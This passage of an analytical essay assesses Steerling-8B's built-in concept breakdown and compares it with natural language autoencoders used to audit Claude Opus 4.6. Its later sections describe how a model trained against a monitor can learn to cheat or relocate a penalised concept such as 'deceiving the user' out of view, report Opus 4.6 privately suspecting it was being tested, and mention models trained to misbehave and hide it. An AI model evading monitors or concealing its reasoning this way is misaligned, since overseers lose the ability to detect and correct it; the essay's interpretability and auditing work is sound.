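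The post also gives no results for harmless requests. Imposing the concept values of a refusal on every prompt could bring the harmful share close to zero but make the model useless. Avoiding that would require a filter to recognise harmful requests first, and the results would depend largely on how good the filter is. Suppressing individual concepts has a similar drawback, because a concept that helps a model explain how to make a weapon may also help it answer a history question. Guide Labs acknowledges that it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

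## Whether the concept breakdown shows what a language model computes

Guide Labs says that people can steer Steerling-8B. It also makes the larger claim that splitting each logit into concepts explains the model's output more reliably than tools applied after training.

### The case for a built-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues connect each of their five conditions for inherent interpretability to a part of the design:

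| Condition | Part of the design meant to meet it |
|---|---|
| The variables help compute the output | The concept module, which sits before the output layer |
| The explanation predicts the effect of an edit | The linear output layer |
| Training has prepared the model for such edits | Training on texts with masked tokens |
| Each description fits its variable | Concept labels from Atlas and the concept loss |
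| The variables cover a stated share of the output | The losses and dropout that push information out of the residual |

They claim only that when a model meets all five conditions, people can answer particular questions about it, such as how much a concept added to a logit. They do not claim that people can then understand the whole model, or any given neuron or attention head in it.

Madsen and colleagues object to post-hoc tools because ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing pushes a model to organise its internal vectors in a way people can read. Probes can find information that the model never uses. They have also recovered linguistic information from randomised word vectors, so a probe's accuracy may come partly from the probe itself. Madsen and colleagues also cite a 2026 finding that random versions of sparse autoencoders did as well as fully trained ones on two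 standard tests. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) gives a more general reason for doubt: there are infinitely many ways to divide a model's internal vectors into directions, and nothing in the finished model singles out one of them.

Different training runs can produce equally accurate models with contradictory explanations for the same input. Madsen and colleagues address this by fixing the concept library before training, so that every run uses the same concepts. But the library covers only the 33,732 known concepts. A second run would learn its own 101,196 unknown concepts, and nothing would make them match those of the first. Even a known concept could have a different vector in each run under the same name.

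### Four measurements and how they scale

Madsen and colleagues track the concept module with four metrics. Two are the concept loss and the independence loss, which they compute on text held out from training. The third, concept contribution, is the share of the logits that comes from known and unknown concepts rather than the residual. The fourth, name alignment, is the 1-to-5 rating of how well a concept's name matches the tokens its vector promotes most.

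The last two columns show the researchers' predictions for Steerling-8B after mid-training, based on results from smaller models. One prediction uses only compute, and the other uses model size and amount of text as separate variables.

| Metric | After pretraining | After mid-training | After instruction tuning | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
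| Independence loss (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 | 2.157 | 0.624 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 | 0.915 | 0.844 |
| Name alignment (higher is better) | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 | 3.87 | 3.97 |

All four metrics improved as compute increased among the smaller models, both autoregressive and diffusion. This favours the design, because a larger network has more capacity to work around its concepts. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the model becomes easier to understand as it grows.

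The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. They report that Steerling-8B's independence loss was lower than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from compute. A formula based on model size and amount of training text fitted the smaller diffusion models better, and the loss is two and a half times as high as that formula predicts. Name alignment was below both predictions. It also peaked near 4 in the first third of pretraining and then fell, while the concept loss dropped early and then rose slowly. Ismail and colleagues found that, with an earlier version of the module, larger models detected concepts only about as well as smaller ones.

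The concept loss also needs a baseline. It averages over 33,732 concepts that are nearly all absent, so almost any prediction that gives concepts low probabilities has a low loss. If a typical chunk had seven labels, a program that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 7 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

Guide Labs reports a better figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, so the model does detect them. But an AUC that high could still mean many false positives for a rare concept. If the AUC for one concept is 96.2%, a passage that contains it ranks on average below 3.8% of the passages that don't, or about 190 out of every 5,000.

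### What an exact sum can prove

Steerling-8B's breakdown always adds up to the original hidden state, because the residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever the known part $\hat{k}$ and the unknown part $\hat{u}$ leave over. Without edits, the module therefore doesn't change the prediction. The Guide Labs documentation for the released software describes the same sum, although one passage gives it as an approximation. Users can check the sum by using the software to extract the original and recombined hidden states, which should agree except for rounding.

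The sum would be just as exact for any other set of directions, however meaningless. Take the earlier invented example, in which the hidden state was (2.5, 1.0) and the logits were 5.50 for "ballot" and 0.75 for "trout". Replace its concepts with two arbitrary ones:

| Part | Value × vector | Added to "ballot" | Added to "trout" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Roman law" | 0.5 × (1, 3) = (0.5, 1.5) | 1.75 | 2.75 |
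| "Shoe sizes" | 0.8 × (2, −1) = (1.6, −0.8) | 2.80 | −2.40 |
| Residual | (0.4, 0.3) | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Total | (2.5, 1.0) | 5.50 | 0.75 |

The totals are exact, and the two concepts account for 83% of the logit for "ballot". Setting "shoe sizes" to 0 while keeping the residual fixed lowers that logit by exactly 2.80, as the table predicts. The nonsense breakdown therefore passes the test of predicting an edit's effect, at least for edits just before the output layer. One could write such a table for any language model with a linear output layer.

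A linear last layer therefore makes it easy to meet the conditions about computing the output and predicting edits. Anything that sets Steerling-8B apart must come from the other three conditions: whether the names are right, how much they cover, and whether the model responds sensibly to edits. After pretraining, the model often did not respond sensibly, since about a third of the concepts failed to activate under steering.

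### What training with the concepts adds

Defenders can reply that "Roman law" and "shoe sizes" were chosen after training, whereas Steerling-8B's main network and concepts developed together. The concept loss favors hidden states in which the labelled concepts are easy to detect, and residual dropout penalizes the model for keeping useful information outside them. On this view, training forced the network to organize its knowledge around the concept library.

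That pressure is weaker than it sounds. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the unknown head, so they don't shape the hidden state. The language-modelling loss may not do much for the concept vectors either. If a vector grows and $\hat{k}$ changes by some amount, the residual changes by the opposite amount and the prediction stays the same. Dropout breaks this balance because a residual entry set to zero can't compensate. (Treating the residual as fixed when updating the weights would also break it.)

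The name alignment scores are the best evidence that training connected names to vectors. The algebra does not make the vector for "state elections" favour "ballot", and random directions would score badly. A model can also predict text well without scoring well on alignment, as the trial that ended teacher forcing early showed.

Name alignment doesn't show that the concepts had to be there from the start. In an ordinary model, one could average the output vectors for "ballot", "recount" and "precinct" and name the result "state elections". That vector would probably align well with its name without any further training. The score also measures only which words a concept promotes, not when the concept is active. A concept could promote exactly the right election words and still be highly active in passages about football.

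A useful control would be to fit the same concept module to the hidden states of a frozen, already trained model of the same size. If that model scored nearly as well on all four metrics, most of the benefit would come from the labels and the module rather than from pretraining with concepts.

### How much of the output has a name

A concept contribution of 0.876 seems to mean that people can read nearly 88% of each prediction. The formula shows why it doesn't:

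$$\text{contribution} = \frac{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k} \cdot W_y| + |\hat{u} \cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon \cdot W_y|}.$$

The contribution includes both the known concepts and the unknown ones, which have no labels from Atlas. In the original "ballot" example, the known concepts add 3.5 to the logit, the unknown one adds 1.5 and the residual adds 0.5. The contribution is therefore 91%, of which the known concepts supply 64 percentage points. If the known concepts added 1.5 and the unknown one 3.5, the contribution would still be 91%, but the known concepts' share of the logit would fall to 27%.

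Madsen and colleagues report only the combined share of known (named) and unknown concepts, and the "over 84%" in the Guide Labs announcement is also combined. These figures therefore don't show whether the known concepts supply most of the output or a small part of it. Anyone could calculate the known concepts' share from the released weights. Removing the residual from the finished model lowers performance only slightly on several benchmarks, which suggests that the known and unknown concepts together provide most of what those tests need. Removing the unknown concepts as well would show how well the model performs with the known concepts alone.

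Madsen and colleagues' own definition also seems to require using the known share. Under that definition, every concept must have a description people can check, and such concepts must cover a stated share of the output. An unknown concept has no description when training ends. The definition doesn't specify how large that share must be, so whether 88% is enough depends on the threshold someone chooses.

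Using absolute values can also overstate the contribution of the known and unknown parts when they largely cancel. Suppose the known part adds 5.0 to a logit, the unknown part subtracts 4.9 and the residual adds 1.0. The contribution of the first two is $9.9/10.9$, or 91%, even though the residual supplies 1.0 of the final logit of 1.1.

Guide Labs names unknown concepts after training by looking at the tokens each one promotes most and labeling it if they have an obvious theme. It found concepts for British spelling, for words meaning "you" in six languages, and for broken Unicode characters. On a coherence score computed from the model's vectors, most unknown concepts fell between 0.20 and 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for known ones, but a language model rated both kinds about equally crisp. Many unknown concepts may well be readable, then, but naming them this way has the same weakness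 as naming the units of a sparse autoencoder. A label can fit the top few tokens and miss the rest of what the concept does.

Madsen and colleagues also argue that giving each concept its own vector avoids superposition, in which a network packs more directions into a space than it has dimensions, so that they overlap. But overlap is unavoidable here, because 33,732 known concepts share 4,096 dimensions and 101,196 unknown ones share at most 256. Different sets of concept values can therefore produce the same total. In two dimensions, for example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (1, 1), so a third concept with that vector could replace the other two without changing any logit. Since both descriptions give the same sum, whether the model produces the right one depends on how well the known head was trained to choose concepts.

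### Overlap that the independence loss can miss

If the unknown part holds a copy of a known concept, the breakdown understates the known concept's contribution, and deleting that concept leaves some of its influence behind. The independence loss discourages such copies, but it detects only linear dependence. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit because the output layer is also linear, which is reasonable for dividing a single logit among concepts. But removing linear dependence doesn't guarantee that the concept's information is gone, because the model generates text over many steps. A word chosen using hidden information becomes input to every later step, where 32 nonlinear layers can use it.

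Even the linear overlap grew after instruction tuning, when the loss rose 85%, from 1.546 to 2.863. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a user's message and the model's answer often involve different concepts, which would make prediction harder than in ordinary text, where neighbouring passages tend to be alike. They haven't tested this explanation. The increase matters because most people would use the instruction-tuned version.

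The loss is hard to interpret because it depends on the number of tokens and the size of the vectors, as well as on how alike the two parts are. As written, the formula squares a sum over the masked tokens but divides by their number only once, so measuring more tokens gives a higher loss. In the earlier example with one dimension, four tokens with identical known and unknown values gave $4^2/3 \approx 5.3$. Eight tokens with the same pattern give $8^2/7 \approx 9.1$, even though the two parts are no more alike. Doubling the size of both parts would multiply the loss by 16. Some of the rise could therefore come from larger concept vectors or a different number of tokens. A correlation would be easier to compare because it doesn't depend on size. Training a nonlinear classifier to recover known concepts from the unknown part and the residual would be a stricter test.

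### The steps before the last layer

The concept module takes the hidden state after all 32 layers have run, when most of the computation that selects the next word is already done. The breakdown can show which topics make a token more likely, but not how the earlier layers produced those topics or selected one particular word among several that fit.

Arithmetic makes this clear. Suppose an invented model has to complete "17 + 25 =", and the logits for two candidate answers split as follows:

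| Part | Added to "42" | Added to "43" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept "arithmetic" | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| Unknown concepts | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Residual | 1.0 | −1.1 | 2.1 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The model gives "42" about 20 times the probability of "43". The concept contribution for "42" is 85%, and "arithmetic" would top the list of reasons. But "arithmetic" raises the scores of both answers equally, so it explains why the model wrote a number but not why it wrote "42" rather than "43". In this example, 70% of the difference between the two answers comes from the residual.

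A larger concept library wouldn't fully show how a language model computes an answer. If the model were asked to add 17 and 25, a high value for a concept called "the answer is 42" would only repeat the result. It wouldn't show whether the model added the digits and carried the one, or recalled the sum from its training text. Input attribution could confirm that "17" and "25" affected the answer, but not what the network did with them.

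A concept breakdown may also fail to show why a model made a false statement. Suppose the model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Concepts such as "Australian cities" would favour Sydney and Canberra alike. The breakdown could be the same whether the model learned something false, copied a mistake from the prompt, or represented the right answer in an earlier layer and still wrote the wrong one.

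This is partly because Atlas assigned the labels from text, before Steerling-8B existed. The labels can record that a passage is about deception or has a formal tone, but not what a model was computing when it wrote the passage.

Researchers can sometimes examine the intermediate steps of a model's computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A map of the model's internal features suggested that it first represented "Texas" and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas feature with one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is evidence of how the model reached its answer, as well as of the answer's topic. The method required a second network that imitates the original, and a great deal of human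 effort for each prompt.

Madsen and colleagues' definition doesn't guarantee explanations of this kind, so their absence doesn't contradict it. But without them, people can conclude less from a list of concepts. The list may be enough to find out why a reply drifted into politics, but usually not why a calculation went wrong.

### Training on the explanation itself

Soon after Steerling-8B's release, a commenter on the forum LessWrong (2026) called it an obvious case of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to produce reassuring signals without changing the behaviour they were supposed to reveal. The commenter warned that Steerling-8B might look interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

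The part about causal effect is wrong if taken literally, because changing a concept value changes the logits by a known amount. But a milder version of the problem could still occur. As in the arithmetic example, a concept could contribute a lot to a logit without affecting the choice between the likely answers.

The warning about training on inspection signals is most serious when developers penalize a model for what a monitor detects. If training penalizes a model whenever a monitor flags thoughts about cheating, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards the model for matching topic labels and doesn't penalize any particular topic, so it puts little pressure on the model to hide, for example, that a passage is about elections.

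The model can still learn to match the labels while making little other use of the concepts. The known head could work as a topic classifier while the model computes its output mostly from the unknown concepts and the residual. The concepts that failed to respond to steering fit this description fairly well, because the model could recognise them in text but its output didn't change when researchers added them.

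Training on the metrics also weakens them as evidence. The model is trained directly to reduce the concept loss and independence loss, and the reconstruction loss and dropout push up the concept contribution. Madsen and colleagues point out that no loss directly trains name alignment. This is true of pretraining, but the steering phases in mid-training reward the model for writing a concept's characteristic words after researchers add that concept's vector, which comes close to training for alignment. The name alignment score of 3.73 from before those phases is therefore cleaner evidence than the later 3.77.

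The objection would become much stronger if developers followed Madsen and colleagues' suggestion for future work to reward a model during later training for which concepts it uses, as well as for what it writes. If a reward penalized a concept such as "deceiving the user", the model could lower that concept's value and carry the same information in its unknown concepts. The concept breakdown would then look better while the behaviour stayed the same. Developers would need a check that played no part in the training.

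### Explanations added after training

Post-hoc tools have meanwhile found problems in models that companies were about to release. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool that Anthropic used to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. It translates a model's internal vector into ordinary English and consists of two networks, both made from copies of the model under study:

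- The verbalizer receives an internal vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a short text $z$ about it.
- The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to recover the vector, giving $\hat{h}$.

Training minimises the average of $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its text leads to a better reconstruction. This loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true, so both networks are first trained on summaries written by another language model, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries. After training, the networks recover 60–80% of the variance in the vectors.

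Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with untranslated replies. The tool also indicated that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. These signs appeared more often in test transcripts than in real use, and less often when the researchers made the prompts more realistic.

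The tool also invents details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, it may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes instead of trusting single sentences, and confirm important findings by other means. In one such test, they edited an explanation to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and turned the edit into a steering direction. Adding this direction to the model changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

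Šekrst and Geld argue that accurately reconstructing a vector from a text shows only that the text identifies the vector. For example, an explanation might read "this state occurs with words like 'sorry', because the model is softening bad news". The reconstructor may need only the first half, so a false reason in the second half might reduce accuracy very little. Šekrst and Geld also point out that true statements about the input helped reconstruction more than false ones, but that the rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

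*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested these autoencoders on auditing tasks, such as detecting when a model had been misled by a hint or had made something up without disclosing it. Every score improved early in training, but longer training made some of them worse. The paper also extended the method to use several layers and positions at once, and reduced the number of false claims.

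Reconstruction accuracy has the same weakness as Steerling-8B's exact sum, because neither can tell a true description from a false one that fits the numbers. In other respects the methods differ a good deal:

| | Steerling-8B's concept breakdown | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Where it looks | After the last layer | Usually one layer, about two-thirds of the way through |
| Vocabulary | 33,732 fixed names, plus unlabelled concepts | Any English text |
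| What it accounts for | Each logit exactly, with a remainder | 60–80% of the variance in a vector |
| Typical error | A name that doesn't fit, or no name at all | A fluent but invented claim |
| What it requires | Training the model with concepts from the start | Training two copies of a finished model |

Because the autoencoder works from a middle layer, it has a better chance of catching a plan or suspicion before the model puts it into words, and its free vocabulary can describe things that nobody thought to label. Steerling-8B's breakdown can't contain an invented claim about a particular passage, and it always gives the same numbers for the same input. The autoencoders currently have the stronger record of finding the cause of strange behaviour, because their explanations led researchers to faulty data they could inspect.

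### Tests that could separate the two approaches

Comparing Steerling-8B with Claude would mostly measure the difference between the models. A fairer test would use a single model with a planted fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their autoencoder in a similar way, giving automated auditors a model that researchers had trained to misbehave and hide the misbehavior. Auditors with the autoencoder found the root cause more often than those with other tools, and could do so without seeing the training data.

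Researchers could plant comparable faults in Steerling-8B and give one group of auditors the concept breakdown, another a post-hoc tool trained on the same model, and a third only the model's output. They would then count the faults each group found and the false leads it followed. Some faults, such as favouring one political party, should match a concept in the library, while others, such as relying on a wrong intermediate result, should not. If the breakdown helped only with faults that match a concept, it would be useful for monitoring topics, but auditors would still need post-hoc tools to find the other faults.

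A second test would measure how well each explanation predicts the model's behaviour. Auditors would use the explanation to forecast how an intervention in an earlier layer will change the text, and researchers would then run the model and score the forecasts. Exact sums and good reconstructions would not automatically make the forecasts better, because neither determines how the later layers respond. To check the claim that a fixed library gives stable explanations, researchers could also train two small models from different random starting points and see whether the same concepts predict the same changes in both.
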